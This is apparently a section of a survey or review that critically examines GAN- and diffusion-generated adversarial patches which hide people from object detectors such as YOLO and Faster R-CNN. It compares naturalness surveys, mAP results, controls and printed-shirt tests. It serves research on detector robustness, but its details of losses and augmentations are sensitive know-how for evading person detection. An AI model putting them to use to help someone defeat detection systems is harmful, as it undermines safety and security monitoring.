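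This is plausible for shadows, creases and ordinary clothing patterns, but less so for a picture of a dog, because a COCO-trained detector has learned to detect dogs rather than ignore them. The teddy-bear patch of Thys and colleagues is a partial counterexample, since it lowered the "person" score by coming to resemble another object. The attack made that picture more recognisable, so fooling the detector and keeping the picture recognisable do not always conflict, at least against YOLOv2.

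A weaker version of the trade-off holds without any assumption about detectors. Every latent vector that satisfies a limit of 10 also satisfies a limit of 50, so

$$\min_{|z_i| \le 50} L(z) \;\le\; \min_{|z_i| \le 10} L(z)$$

Measured by the loss, the best patch under the looser limit is at least as effective as the best patch under the tighter one. For the same reason, a search over all possible pixels can in principle do at least as well as a search over a generator's pictures. The inequality does not determine how much a looser limit lowers the loss, if at all, and a real search may miss the minimum in either case.

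To examine the trade-off, Hu and colleagues made five patches whose latent vectors had different infinity norms. The infinity norm is the largest absolute value in the vector, which is what clipping limits. They asked ten people to rank the patches by naturalness, then plotted the average ranks against the mAP of YOLOv4-tiny under attack. The less natural a patch looked, the lower the mAP, and they report that the infinity norm correlated with both.

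Five patches can support a claim about the direction of the relationship between naturalness and mAP. This description implies that the order by naturalness matches the order by mAP exactly. Two unrelated orders of five items have a 1 in 120 chance of matching, so this would be fairly good evidence of a link if the five patches were typical of what the method produces. But each search starts from a random vector, and one patch per norm is not enough to separate the effect of the norm from the effect of the starting vector. Five points are also too few to show whether naturalness declines steadily or drops suddenly beyond some norm, which someone choosing $\tau$ would need to know.

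The experiment also leaves the cause open. A search that runs longer or progresses faster will tend to produce both a stronger attack and a latent vector with a larger norm. The larger norm might damage the picture directly, or it might only reflect how far the search had gone in replacing doglike features with effective ones. Researchers could test this by scaling random latent vectors to the same norms, without any attack, and asking people to rank those pictures too. If they looked equally strange, the norm alone would explain the distortion.

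The ten people's ranking shows that some patches looked more natural than others, but not how many of the five were recognisable as dogs. Hu and colleagues also see the trade-off in three anime-face patches from StyleGAN2, with mAP values of 34.3%, 36.1% and 40.2%, but there they rely on their own judgement of how the faces look.

They offer a second explanation for why their patches looked less natural than real photographs: the limited power of the GANs available at the time. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) similarly presents diffusion models as a source of better and more varied patches without mode collapse, in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of picture. A weak generator would make every patch worse, including the one at the start of the search, but it cannot explain why a picture deteriorates while the generator stays frozen. Pavlitskaya and colleagues saw this happen when their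 DCGAN flower patches grew darker with each epoch.

### Adding a classifier to the loss

Lapid and colleagues had the same difficulty with their black-box attack. They report that their generated patches were often "highly abstract" and diverged significantly from the generator's image manifold, the range of pictures it has learned to make. Every patch in their search is still a picture that BigGAN can produce, so the divergence is from the pictures it produces for ordinary latent vectors. This matters for the explanation based on weak generators, because the patches are being compared with BigGAN's normal output, not with photographs.

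The observation is informal, since Lapid and colleagues do not say how many patches looked abstract or who judged them. It still carries some weight because it comes from a separate group whose search used no gradients, and because it counts against their own argument for using a GAN, which was that searching a generator's latent space keeps patches close to natural pictures.

Their remedy was to put the missing goal into the loss:

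$$L_{total} = L_{det} + 0.1\, L_{tv} + \lambda_{cls} L_{cls}$$

To compute the classifier term $L_{cls}$, the attacker runs the patch through a ResNet-50 network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The term is low when the network assigns the patch to the chosen class. The network runs on the attacker's own computer, so this step requires no additional access to the detector.

Lapid and colleagues call $L_{cls}$ a classification loss but do not give its formula. Such a loss is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen class. If that form is used with a weight $\lambda_{cls}$ of 0.2, a patch with $p = 0.01$ adds about 0.92 to the total loss, while one with $p = 0.9$ adds only 0.02. The detection term for a photograph with a single detected person is at most 1. An unrecognisable patch would therefore add about as much to the loss as a complete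 failure to hide the person. Once the classifier recognises the class, the classification term would almost vanish, leaving the search to lower the detection term.

With only a general reward for realism, the depicted object can change while the patch still looks realistic. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained a GAN and an attack together, the discriminator kept the patch looking like a flower, but the flower changed from a dandelion to a daisy during training. A classifier term penalises such a change because it scores one particular class.

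The remedy can fail because ResNet-50 is itself a neural network and can be fooled. The search could produce a pattern that ResNet-50 labels as a dog but people find meaningless. Even if ResNet-50 labels the patch as a dog, an object detector might not detect a dog on the shirt, because the detector has different training data and has to find the patch within a larger scene, whereas ResNet-50 receives the patch by itself.

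Showing that the classifier helps would require making patches with and without it, from the same starting vectors, and asking people what they see. Lapid and colleagues compared classifier weights of 0.1 and 0.2 in their main results but did not include a weight of zero. They also ran an ablation, which varies one part of a method at a time to find out what it contributes. They said it was meant to assess visual quality, among other things, but the findings they report for the classifier weight concern attack strength.

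Lapid and colleagues introduced the classifier term to make the patch resemble its class, but in the ablation they describe it as crucial for making the object detector misclassify. They conclude that a higher weight on this term improves the attack, yet in their main results, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 mostly weakens it. If a higher weight did improve the attack, that would count against an inevitable trade-off between recognisability and effectiveness, because a stronger pull towards a recognisable class would make the patch more effective. Because the ablation and the main results conflict, the classifier's effect on the attack is unclear, and its effect on what people see in the patch is untested.

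## What the patches look like and how people rated them

Most descriptions of GAN patches come from the researchers who made them. These descriptions are informal, but a researcher can watch one patch change over thousands of steps, while survey participants see only a selection of finished patches. Pavlitskaya and colleagues, for example, made flower patches in several ways and described in detail what happened to the flower each time.

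### Flower patches, run by run

They attacked YOLOv3 and wanted one patch at a fixed position to suppress detections of the objects around it as well as the object underneath. Most runs used a single COCO photograph with cyclists and cars. They trained a DCGAN on photographs of daisies, dandelions, roses, sunflowers and tulips. They first removed pictures of flower fields and of people holding flowers, which cut the collection from 4,242 photographs to 1,385 but gave the generator the simpler task of producing single flowers.

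In the first attempt at joint training, each step updated the discriminator and the generator once before the attack adjusted the patch. The resulting patches were highly distorted, did not resemble the flower photographs, and had no effect on the detector's boxes around them.

Updating the generator a second time in each epoch, using the detector's loss, gave better pictures. After 4,000 epochs the patch still resembled the training images. Between 2,000 and 4,000 epochs, however, the dandelion became a daisy, because a DCGAN takes no category label that could hold it to one flower. YOLOv3 missed the person under the patch at both points, but this may have been simply because the patch covered that person.

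A third version updated the generator once per epoch, after the discriminator and the patch. Its patch suppressed more of the neighbouring boxes, but the generator had clearly not learned what the flower photographs look like. Pavlitskaya and colleagues show this result after 1,000 epochs, while their pictures from the version with two updates come from 2,000 epochs or later, so shorter training may explain part of the difference.

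They then trained a DCGAN on flowers for 2,000 epochs, froze it and searched its latent space. The resulting patches grew darker with every epoch whether the program enlarged the DCGAN's 64-pixel output to 100 pixels or kept it at its original size, so the enlargement was not the cause.

BigGAN's label was set to "daisy" throughout, but after 7,000 epochs the patch was completely black, so a class-conditional generator does not guarantee what the patch shows. The black patch still stopped YOLOv3 from detecting the person to its left. In a later test by the same group, a plain black square also lowered detection scores sharply, so the patch may not have needed any trace of a daisy to work.

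Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried two remedies for the darkening. One, which they call latent shift, blends random values into the patch in every epoch before the program pastes it into the photograph. With BigGAN, the black stayed in the background and the flowers were clearly visible. The DCGAN patch turned into something like noise, which longer training did not fix, and the attack became weaker.

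The other remedy was the random variation that Thys and colleagues had used. Before each pasting, the program multiplied the patch's contrast by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, shifted its brightness by up to 0.1 either way and added a little noise. As a side effect, the DCGAN patch still looked like a flower after 5,000 epochs, but the confidence scores for nearby objects were slightly higher. The BigGAN daisy's background, previously black, now resembled a field.

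All of these patches had to work on only one photograph. For a universal patch, meant to work on any photograph, Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained on 1,101 COCO images with people, cars and bicycles, and kept the random changes in brightness and contrast. The BigGAN patches remained the most natural-looking of all their universal patches, including a daisy that they made with the published code of Hu and colleagues. The DCGAN patch was distorted and "no longer recognizable as a flower", although the same generator with the same random changes had produced a recognisable flower when the patch targeted a single photograph.

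This is a plain report that a human viewer could not tell what a patch depicted. It rests on one patch from a small generator, and the viewers were its makers. But they knew the generator had been trained only on flowers, and people usually recognise a shape more easily when they know what to expect, so a stranger would probably have done no better.

### Unrealistic results from Hu and colleagues' method

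Random changes to the patch do not always improve its appearance. Hu and colleagues got unrealistic patches when they used blur and partial covering, and their figures suggest that these changes did not strengthen the attack either. When they tested partly covered patches on YOLOv4-tiny, the mAP was 37.25% for a patch made with random covering and 34.92% for one made without it. The lower mAP means a slightly stronger attack. When they tested blurred patches, the mAP was 15.07% for a patch made with blur and 12.92% for one made without it.

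The starting point of the search also matters. In *AdvART*, Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues (2023) ran Hu and colleagues' method from several latent vectors, with both BigGAN and StyleGAN, and some of the results they show are unrealistic patterns. They conclude that the method does not always produce a natural-looking picture. They do not report how many runs they made or what share failed, so their figure shows that bad runs occur but not how often. They also had a reason to show bad runs, because AdvART is a competing method. It uses no generator and optimises the pixels of a patch while keeping it close to a chosen work of art.

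Their observation is still credible because Lapid and colleagues also got highly abstract patches from BigGAN, and because it is consistent with the loose clipping limit in Hu and colleagues' default settings.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, mention in passing that GAN patches from earlier work resembled a Pomeranian dog to the human eye. This is some evidence that a GAN patch can keep its depicted category, especially since the group was criticising GAN methods. But people who have read that a patch is supposed to show a dog will find the dog more easily than a passer-by would, so a researcher's report that the object has disappeared is more convincing than a report that it is still there.

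### Surveys of human viewers

Several groups asked people from outside the project to judge how natural their patches looked. Depending on the study, participants voted yes or no, gave a rating, or chose between patches.

Hu and colleagues ran two surveys in which people voted on patches, with 24 different participants in each. In the first, participants saw 15 patches in random order and voted for every one that looked natural to them. Three were GAN patches made with Hu and colleagues' own method, and the other twelve were older patches by Thys and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues (2020). A patch's naturalness score is the percentage of participants who voted for it. Two of the GAN patches scored 66.7% and 75.0%, compared with 8.3% for a patch by Thys and colleagues and 50.0% for one by Wu and colleagues.

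These scores correspond to 16 and 18 of the 24 voters for the GAN patches, 2 for the patch by Thys and colleagues, and 12 for the one by Wu and colleagues. The gap between 2 and 16 votes is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 12 and 16 could be. With 24 voters, a score of 66.7% has a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 82%. The survey is therefore good evidence that the GAN patches looked more natural than the patch by Thys and colleagues (2019), but weak evidence that they looked more natural than the best alternative, by Wu and colleagues (2020).

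In the second survey, 24 participants saw six GAN patches together with six real images. Hu and colleagues report that one of their patches looked natural to 15 participants (62.5%), and a photograph from a website about dog breeds looked natural to all 24.

*Diffusion to Confusion*, which introduced a patch made with a diffusion model, includes a larger survey with a very different result. Its 114 participants first looked at several examples that illustrated what the researchers meant by a naturalistic patch. They then marked each patch in a series as natural or unnatural. A patch by Hu and colleagues' method scored 14.03%, the new diffusion patch 69.29%, and the patch by Thys and colleagues 2.63%. A patch by Tan and colleagues, from 2021, scored 0.01% and a real photograph 99.99%. (With 114 people a single vote is worth almost 0.9%, so these last two figures presumably stand for nobody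 and everybody.)

Lapid and colleagues asked 40 people to rate how natural nine patches looked on a scale from 1 to 7. They told participants that a natural image depicts the real world, with realistic scenes and genuine lighting and structure, and showed the patches in random order. Three patches were by Lapid and colleagues, and three were made with Hu and colleagues' method. The paper's text attributes the other three to Wu and colleagues, but its results table attributes them to Thys and colleagues.

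Lapid and colleagues converted the average ratings to a scale from 0 to 100%. Their own patches scored 58%, 74% and 85%, the three made with Hu and colleagues' method scored 54%, 100% and 25%, and the older patches scored 30%, 12% and 0%. If a rating of 1 became 0% and a rating of 7 became 100%, all 40 people must have given one patch the top rating and another the bottom rating. More likely, Lapid and colleagues stretched the scale so that the lowest average became 0% and the highest became 100%. In that case, the 100% would mean only that the patch had the highest average rating of the nine.

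Guesmi and colleagues asked 20 people aged 19 to 59, none of whom knew the subject, to score patches from 0 to 100%. The score covered both how natural a patch looked and whether it was free of conspicuous patterns. AdvART received 94.45%, Hu and colleagues' method 47.75%, a pattern called Universal Physical Camouflage (UPC) 18.15%, and the patch by Thys and colleagues 15%.

Chen and colleagues also had participants score patches out of 100, in two surveys of 30 people each. The first compared their latent diffusion patch with four older kinds, including the one by Hu and colleagues. The second mixed three latent diffusion patches with three photographs of real cats. They report a score of 87.3% for their method and say it clearly outscored the older ones.

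In the second half of the survey in *Diffusion to Confusion*, participants saw a diffusion patch next to a GAN patch made with Hu and colleagues' method, both optimised against the same detector, and chose the more natural one. On average, 80.8% chose the diffusion patch. The share was highest for the patches against YOLOv4, at 93.0%, and lowest for those against YOLOv3-tiny and Faster R-CNN, at 64.0% each.

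In *Diff-NAT* (AAAI 2026), Yan, Zou and colleagues asked 45 people to each pick the four most natural-looking of 16 patches. One of the paper's own diffusion patches, optimised against YOLOv3, was picked most often, by 34 participants (75.56%). No other patch scored above 37.78%, so neither of the two patches made with Hu and colleagues' method can have scored higher than that. This limit is not as low as it sounds, because each participant had only four picks, which fixed the average score across the 16 patches at 25%.

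The table shows how one method did in the five papers whose results allow a comparison.

| Survey | People | Task | Hu and colleagues' method | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, with older patches | 24 | Vote for every patch that looks natural | 66.7%, 75.0% | (same) |
| Hu and colleagues, with real images | 24 | Vote for every image that looks natural | 62.5% | (same) |
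| *Diffusion to Confusion* | 114 | Natural or unnatural, after seeing examples | 14.03% | 69.29% |
| Lapid and colleagues | 40 | Rate from 1 to 7, after reading a definition | 54%, 100%, 25% | 58%, 74%, 85% |
| Guesmi and colleagues | 20 | Score naturalness and lack of conspicuous patterns | 47.75% | 94.45% |
| Yan and colleagues | 45 | Pick four of 16 patches | at most 37.78% | 75.56% (best of six) |

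### Why one method scored anywhere from 14% to 100%

Chance cannot explain this spread. In Hu and colleagues' first survey, 16 of 24 people accepted a GAN patch as natural, compared with 16 of 114 in *Diffusion to Confusion*. Samples of this size would almost never differ by so much if both groups had been judging the same thing in the same way.

The choice of patches probably affects the ratings a great deal. In the survey by Lapid and colleagues, the same 40 people used the same definition to rate three patches made with Hu and colleagues' method, and the patches scored 25%, 54% and 100%. Even if the conversion exaggerates the differences, one of these patches scored higher than every other patch in the survey, and another scored lower than one of the old noise patterns. Because the method's output varies this much, it has no single naturalness score, and whoever prepares a survey can unintentionally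 make it look good or bad by choosing a particular patch. A fair comparison would run each method many times and pick patches at random.

This variation also weakens the conclusion that Lapid and colleagues drew from their averages of 72.3% for their own patches and 59.6% for those made with Hu and colleagues' method. Both methods search a BigGAN, so a better generator cannot explain the difference. The tighter clipping or the added classifier could explain it, but so could the choice of patches, since each set has only three and one set ranges from 25% to 100%.

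Participants also judge a patch against whatever else they see. Twelve of the 15 patches in Hu and colleagues' first survey came from methods that did not use a generator, so a slightly smeared dog may have looked quite natural by comparison. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, the dog was shown with a diffusion patch and a photograph. However, the comparison set is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Hu and colleagues report a score of 62.5% when their patches were placed among real images, only a little lower than in the first survey. This is a rough check, because the participants and some of the patches may have differed between the two surveys, but it gives no sign that including photographs lowers a GAN patch's score to 14%.

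The examples participants saw first may have had a larger effect. Hu and colleagues let each person decide what "natural" means, whereas *Diffusion to Confusion* used examples to set a standard in advance. If those examples were clean, sharp pictures, a patch with a distorted face would have looked unnatural by comparison. The definition Lapid and colleagues used also favours photographs, because a cartoon animal, though normal on a T-shirt, does not depict the real world with genuine lighting. Guesmi and colleagues combined two questions in one score, so somebody who found a patch realistic but eye-catching had no clear way to answer.

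Different tasks give different percentages even when people's opinions are identical. If everybody rated a patch 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, the simplest conversion would give it a score of 67%. In a yes-or-no vote, the same patch could get 100%, because everybody might count a 5 as natural. If participants could pick only four of 16 patches, and four others were slightly better, it would get 0%. The percentages in the table are therefore not on the same scale, and averaging them would be meaningless. Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

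The researchers who ran these surveys were testing their own methods, and they chose the patches, the competitors and the wording. Hu and colleagues' method came first in its own survey, and in each later survey the new method had the highest average or the best single patch. Some of this is likely to be real progress, since later researchers could build on earlier work and had better generators. But the same pattern could appear without any progress if each survey favoured the method of the researchers who ran it. This is less of a concern for *Diffusion to Confusion*, because Jun-Cheng Chen is an author of both that paper and the one by Hu and colleagues. The group presumably knew how to get good results from the older method, although it was still presenting a new one.

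Some findings hold despite these problems. The patch by Thys and colleagues scored 8.3%, 2.63% and 15% in three surveys with different tasks and participants, and the GAN patch in the same survey scored several times higher each time. In the two surveys that published a score for a real photograph, the photograph received nearly every vote and the GAN patches scored much lower. GAN patches therefore ranked between noise patterns and photographs, but how close they came to either varied between surveys.

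### "Natural" and "what does this show?"

None of the surveys above asked participants to name the object on a patch. In Hu and colleagues' survey, 62.5% of participants accepted a patch as natural, but the survey did not measure how many of them saw a dog.

*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) reports a survey in which participants rated eight pictures of T-shirts from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). The shirts differed only in their pattern. An adversarial texture optimised against Faster R-CNN averaged 4.89, while the two ordinary textures in the survey averaged 5.05 and 6.08. The adversarial texture did well because it resembled normal fabric. A fabric texture does not have to depict anything, so its high rating does not show that people recognised an object in it.

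This survey also differed from the others by showing the pattern on a garment. That is closer to what an attacker needs, because passers-by judge a shirt, not an isolated square picture. But it makes the survey a worse test of whether people can recognise the image, since folds and distance make any picture harder to identify.

One patch by Pavlitskaya and colleagues clearly showed a daisy on a black background, while another was completely black and no longer showed a daisy. Someone might well call the daisy picture unnatural, but a black square on a shirt would hardly surprise anyone. A naturalness score could therefore rank the black patch higher, although only the daisy patch still shows its depicted category.

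The two judgements are probably related in many cases. If a BigGAN dog has lost its eyes and legs, people are likely to find it both harder to name and less natural. The definition by Lapid and colleagues requires a realistic scene, so a patch with a high score most likely showed something that people could recognise. But they might have seen a cat where the generator's label was "dog", and this would not have lowered the score.

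Researchers could easily test recognition directly by showing participants one patch at a time and asking them to write down what it shows. Participants would see no examples or list of answers, since people can guess correctly a quarter of the time when given four options. The researchers would have to decide beforehand how exact an answer must be. Pavlitskaya and colleagues judged their failed patch by whether it was recognisable as a flower, which is an easier standard than "daisy". For a dog patch, the answer "animal" might or might not count.

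The same people, or a similar group, would also have to name what they see in ordinary pictures that the same generator made from the same label. If 90% of them recognised the dog in an ordinary BigGAN picture and 40% did in the patches (invented numbers), the attack would explain the difference. If both figures were 40%, the generator would explain the low recognition rate.

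## What attack scores on detectors show

An attack score measures whether a detector misses the person wearing the patch. GAN patches often score well, though usually not as well as the pixel-optimised patch by Thys and colleagues. The score also depends on the detector, the size of the patch and how much of the body it covers, so it means little unless compared with the score of a blank patch of the same size.

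### Dog patches on the INRIA photographs

Hu and colleagues optimised a BigGAN dog patch against each of six detectors and measured the mAP on the INRIA test photographs. The table gives mAP in percent, and the detectors would score 100% without a patch. The second column shows each detector's mAP with the patch made for it, and the third shows its mAP with the patch made for YOLOv4-tiny.

| Detector | Dog patch made for this detector | Dog patch made for YOLOv4-tiny | Patch by Thys and colleagues | Plain grey | Random noise |
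|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06 | 34.68 | 2.13 | 72.66 | 75.03 |
| YOLOv3 | 34.93 | 37.79 | 22.51 | 74.17 | 73.75 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02 | 21.69 | 8.74 | 67.52 | 78.91 |
| YOLOv4 | 22.63 | 46.80 | 12.89 | 66.52 | 76.71 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.67 | 8.67 | 3.25 | 64.74 | 75.74 |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47 | 59.97 | 39.41 | 61.54 | 73.00 |

A dog patch made for a given detector always lowered its mAP more than the grey patch did, but the margin varied widely. On YOLOv4-tiny, mAP was 64.74% with the grey patch and 56 points lower with the dog patch. On Faster R-CNN, mAP was only 19 points lower with the dog patch than with the grey one.

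The patch by Thys and colleagues was stronger than the dog patch in every row, although they had optimised it only against YOLOv2. The gap ranges from about 1 point on YOLOv3-tiny to 12 on YOLOv3. Its direction is expected, since a pixel search has more freedom. The 2.13% on YOLOv2 isn't directly comparable with the 26% recall that Thys and colleagues reported for their best patch, because they randomly rotated, rescaled and altered the patch during testing and measured recall at a single threshold, whereas Hu and colleagues pasted it facing straight ahead and calculated mAP.

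The 8.67% on YOLOv4-tiny is also a favourable result for the GAN method. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) reports an average of 14.95% for three patches made from different starting vectors, including the one that scored 8.67%. The other two must have averaged about 18.1%, so changing only the starting vector can double the score.

Other groups have rerun the method with mixed results. Lapid and colleagues got 14.5% on YOLOv4-tiny, close to that three-patch average, although they used a somewhat larger patch. *DAP* (2024), which introduces a rival patch, reports 47.57% for the method on YOLOv3, compared with Hu and colleagues' 34.93%.

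Lapid and colleagues also published each detector's score without a patch. They did not set this score to 100%, so the scores under attack should be compared with it. Their version of SSD scored 72.4% on clean photographs, so the 35.9% it scored under Hu and colleagues' method is about half its normal performance. The same method lowered the score of their version of DETR from 95.4% to 86.6%, hardly lower than the 88.7% they got from a crude random search over pixels. Their own black-box GAN method lowered DETR's score further, to between 57.3% and 77.7% across eight settings.

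### Birds and anime faces

The attack also works with other pictures. Hu and colleagues made bird patches that scored 23.4% on YOLOv2 (a bulbul), 12.57% on YOLOv3-tiny (a penguin) and 25.16% on YOLOv4-tiny (a peacock). The dog patches in the table scored lower on all three detectors, but this does not establish that dogs make better patches, because they optimised each bird patch against only one detector and the starting vector alone can change the score by about ten points.

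The three anime-face patches from StyleGAN2 scored between 34.3% and 40.2% on YOLOv4-tiny. They were much weaker than the dog patch, but their scores were still far below the grey patch's 64.74%. COCO has the labels "dog" and "bird" but none for drawn faces, so a patch can hide someone even if the detector has no label for what it depicts. However, a detector might label the face itself "person". A small box around the face would not overlap enough with the reference box for the wearer, so it would count as a false alarm and could lower the mAP slightly.

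### Separating the attack from the covered body

The grey patch left mAP between 61.54% and 74.17%, so covering part of the body accounts for a substantial part of the drop. Unoptimised patches also differ in their effect. On YOLOv4-tiny, plain white gave 59.66% and random noise 75.74%, a difference of 16 points.

*Diffusion to Confusion* includes another control, an ordinary picture from a diffusion model before any optimisation against a detector. Averaged over nine detectors, the picture gave an mAP of 66.21%, compared with 72.78% for random noise. On the six detectors in the table above, the picture averaged 65.6%, and the grey patch in Hu and colleagues' test averaged 67.9%. The ordinary picture therefore hid people about as well as a grey square, and most of an adversarial patch's effect comes from the optimisation. This comparison is approximate because it combines two sets of experiments,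 and a similar control with an unoptimised BigGAN dog would be more informative for GAN patches.

The grey patch also helps in judging whether an attack transfers, meaning that a patch made for one detector works on another. Some of the dog patches transferred well. The one made for Faster R-CNN brought YOLOv2 down to 28.26%, and the one made for YOLOv3-tiny brought YOLOv3 down to 28.81%, lower than the 34.93% from the patch made for YOLOv3 itself. But the patch made for YOLOv3 brought Faster R-CNN down only to 61.78%. That is more than a third below the detector's score on clean photographs, but plain grey lowered the score about as much, to 61.54%.

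Subtracting the grey patch's effect can make an attack look too weak when the grey patch itself causes many misses, according to *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026). The paper proposes a conditional success rate, which counts only the people whom the model still finds behind a grey patch. In an invented example, a detector finds 100 people in clean photographs, 65 of them when they wear grey patches, and 10 of those 65 when they wear adversarial patches. It misses the other 35 with either patch. The uncorrected success rate is 90%, and subtracting the 35 misses that grey also causes leaves 55%. The conditional rate is 55 out of 65, or 85%, because it leaves out the people whom the grey patch had already hidden. Published mAP values are not enough to calculate this rate because they do not show which people each patch hid.

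A larger patch gives the attack more room but also covers more of the body. In a separate test by Hu and colleagues on YOLOv4-tiny, the average precision for people fell from 95.04% at the smallest of six patch scales to 1.64% at the largest, which was six times the smallest. Without a grey patch at every size, nobody can tell how much each effect contributed to the fall. Hu and colleagues also took the dog patch made on INRIA and tested it on MPII, a set of photographs of people in various activities. The mAP was 0.51%, even lower than on INRIA, but they report no grey patch for MPII.

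### A black square on COCO

Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared universal patches on 45 COCO test images. They placed one patch at the same position in every image, so it did not necessarily cover a person. They scored YOLOv3 on many categories at once, and its mAP without a patch was 43.8%. A plain black square reduced this to 4.2% and the optimised patches reduced it to between 3.4% and 4.4%, so one GAN patch was slightly less effective than the black square.

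The average precision for "person" separates the patches much better:

| Patch | mAP, all categories (%) | Average precision, "person" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 80.3 |
| Black square | 4.2 | 55.2 |
| Pixel-optimised | 3.4 | 28.4 |
| Daisy made with the code of Hu and colleagues | 3.8 | 40.4 |
| BigGAN daisy, latent shift | 3.8 | 41.8 |
| BigGAN, random brightness and contrast (two patches) | 4.4 and 4.1 | 39.3 and 32.0 |
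| DCGAN flower, random brightness and contrast | 3.8 | 41.2 |
| DCGAN and attack trained together | 3.9 | 46.0 |

The mAP values in the first column vary so little because mAP is an average over many categories. With the black square, the average precision was 55.2% for "person", 3.1% for "car" and 0% for "bicycle". These values add up to 58.3, so a mean of 4.2% must cover at least 14 categories. "Person" therefore makes up at most a fourteenth of the average, and even a drop from 55.2% to 28.4% in that category lowers the mAP by less than two points.

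In the "person" column, every optimised patch was more effective than the black square, and the pixel-optimised patch was the most effective. This contradicts the paper's text, where Pavlitskaya and colleagues write that the patch made with Hu and colleagues' code had the best result for "person". With only 45 test images, small differences between the GAN patches are not reliable.

### Similar scores from different pictures

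The same results show that an attack score is a poor guide to what a patch looks like. The average precision for "person" was 41.2% with the DCGAN patch, which no longer looked like a flower, and 39.3% with one of the natural-looking BigGAN patches.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues saw an "evident trade-off" between appearance and attack strength because their two kinds of DCGAN patch lowered mAP more than the BigGAN patches with random brightness and contrast did. For the "person" class, however, those BigGAN patches were stronger, so the evidence for a trade-off in this experiment depends on which score one uses.

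*DAP* provides a more controlled comparison because it varies the latent clipping limit in Hu and colleagues' method while keeping YOLOv3 as the detector. The mAP was 52.81% with a limit of 1, 47.57% with the usual limit of 50 and 49.67% with a limit of 100. Tightening the limit from 50 to 1 therefore weakened the attack by only about five points, and loosening it to 100 did not strengthen it. *DAP* also reports that lower limits gave more natural-looking patches. The differences in mAP are smaller than the variation Hu and colleagues found between starting vectors on YOLOv4-tiny, so they may be partly chance. If they hold up, a lower limit could give a more natural-looking patch with little loss of attack strength, and an mAP near 50% could come from either a fairly natural patch or a strange one.

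How well a defence works against a patch gives some information about the patch's appearance, but not about the category it depicts. *Diffusion to Confusion* tested a defence called Segment and Complete, which tries to find the patch in a photograph so that the detector can ignore it. With this defence, YOLOv2's mAP rose from 2.68% to 24.53% for the patch by Thys and colleagues, but only from 12.06% to 16.32% for the GAN patch. *Diffusion to Confusion* suggests that the defence had difficulty with natural-looking patches because it had learned from noise patches. The GAN patch presumably differed from noise in ways that affected the defence, but it could have done so without looking like a dog.

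### Filmed tests with a printed shirt

Hu and colleagues printed the dog patch made for YOLOv4-tiny on a T-shirt. They filmed a person wearing it next to a person in an ordinary shirt, about two metres from the camera, while both took single steps in each direction. The detector found the person in the ordinary shirt in every frame. Its recall for the person in the dog shirt was 23.80% in a laboratory, 24.49% in a living room, 38.46% in a hallway, 44.33% on a balcony and 43.14% on grass.

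The patch thus still worked after being printed and filmed, at least over small movements. Detection of the second person shows that the camera and detector were working, but an ordinary shirt is not the best control for a shirt with a large picture on it. A shirt with a normal photograph of a dog would show how much of the effect came from the optimisation. An earlier filmed study, *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019), used stricter controls when it tried to hide a green vase from YOLOv2, comparing adversarial patches with both a white patch and no patch.

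*Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* reports the detector's average confidence and recall in further filmed tests. For a person facing the camera indoors, the patch lowered average confidence from 0.896 to 0.467, and recall was 38.9% at a threshold of 0.5. Outdoors, average confidence with the patch was 0.501 and recall was 50.5%. Because these averages are so close to the threshold, the detector might have found the person in many more frames with a somewhat lower threshold. The attack was weaker when the person turned, and outdoors the detector found the turning person 82.4% of the time.

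The printed patches did worse in *DAP*, where people held them up in 100 test pictures. Patches made with Hu and colleagues' method hid the person from YOLOv3-tiny in 30% of cases, or 20% when the paper was creased, and from YOLOv7 in 18%. *DAP*'s own patch did much better, but its makers had an interest in that result. A crumpled sheet is also a harder test than a shirt facing the camera, so the two sets of figures do not necessarily conflict.

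### Two ways to hide the wearer

Even a perfect attack score would not show whether the detector recognised the dog. The earlier example of the man in the dog shirt can illustrate this if we follow the "dog" score for the box around him as well as the "person" score, with a threshold of 0.4 (all numbers are invented).

| | Objectness | P(person) | P(dog) | Score for "person" | Score for "dog" | Reported label |
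|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.855 | 0.018 | Person |
| Attack lowers objectness | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.095 | 0.002 | None |
| Attack changes the label | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.810 | Dog |

In both attacks, the detector fails to detect the man as a person, and his box contributes the same amount to the mAP for "person". Lowering objectness to 0.1 suppresses every label on that box, since even a dog probability of 1 would give a score of only 0.1. Changing the label instead gives "dog" a score of 0.81. Hu and colleagues minimise the product of objectness and the probability of "person", so their search can lower either or both. They describe the people they hide as "either invisible or misclassified" but do not report how often each happened.

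Thys and colleagues measured the two ways separately for pixel-optimised patches on YOLOv2. Lowering only the probability of "person" left recall at 77.58%, not far below the level for random noise. Lowering the product of that probability and objectness left recall at 39.31%, and lowering objectness alone left it at 26%. Changing the label was therefore the weaker method on that detector. If GAN patches behaved the same way, most of the people they hid would have disappeared because of low objectness, with no box labelled "dog". But Lapid and colleagues found the product more effective than objectness alone for their GAN patches, so the YOLOv2 result may not carry over.

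A real detector also outputs many boxes. It can give the box around the man a low objectness score and still draw a smaller box around his shirt with the label "dog", so it may have detected the picture even when it misses the man. *APRICOT* (2019), which presents a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches, notes that patches sometimes produce many small, overlapping detections of their own. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) gives this as a reason not to use such a patch to hide a Jeep, because false detections on the patch would replace the detection of the Jeep.

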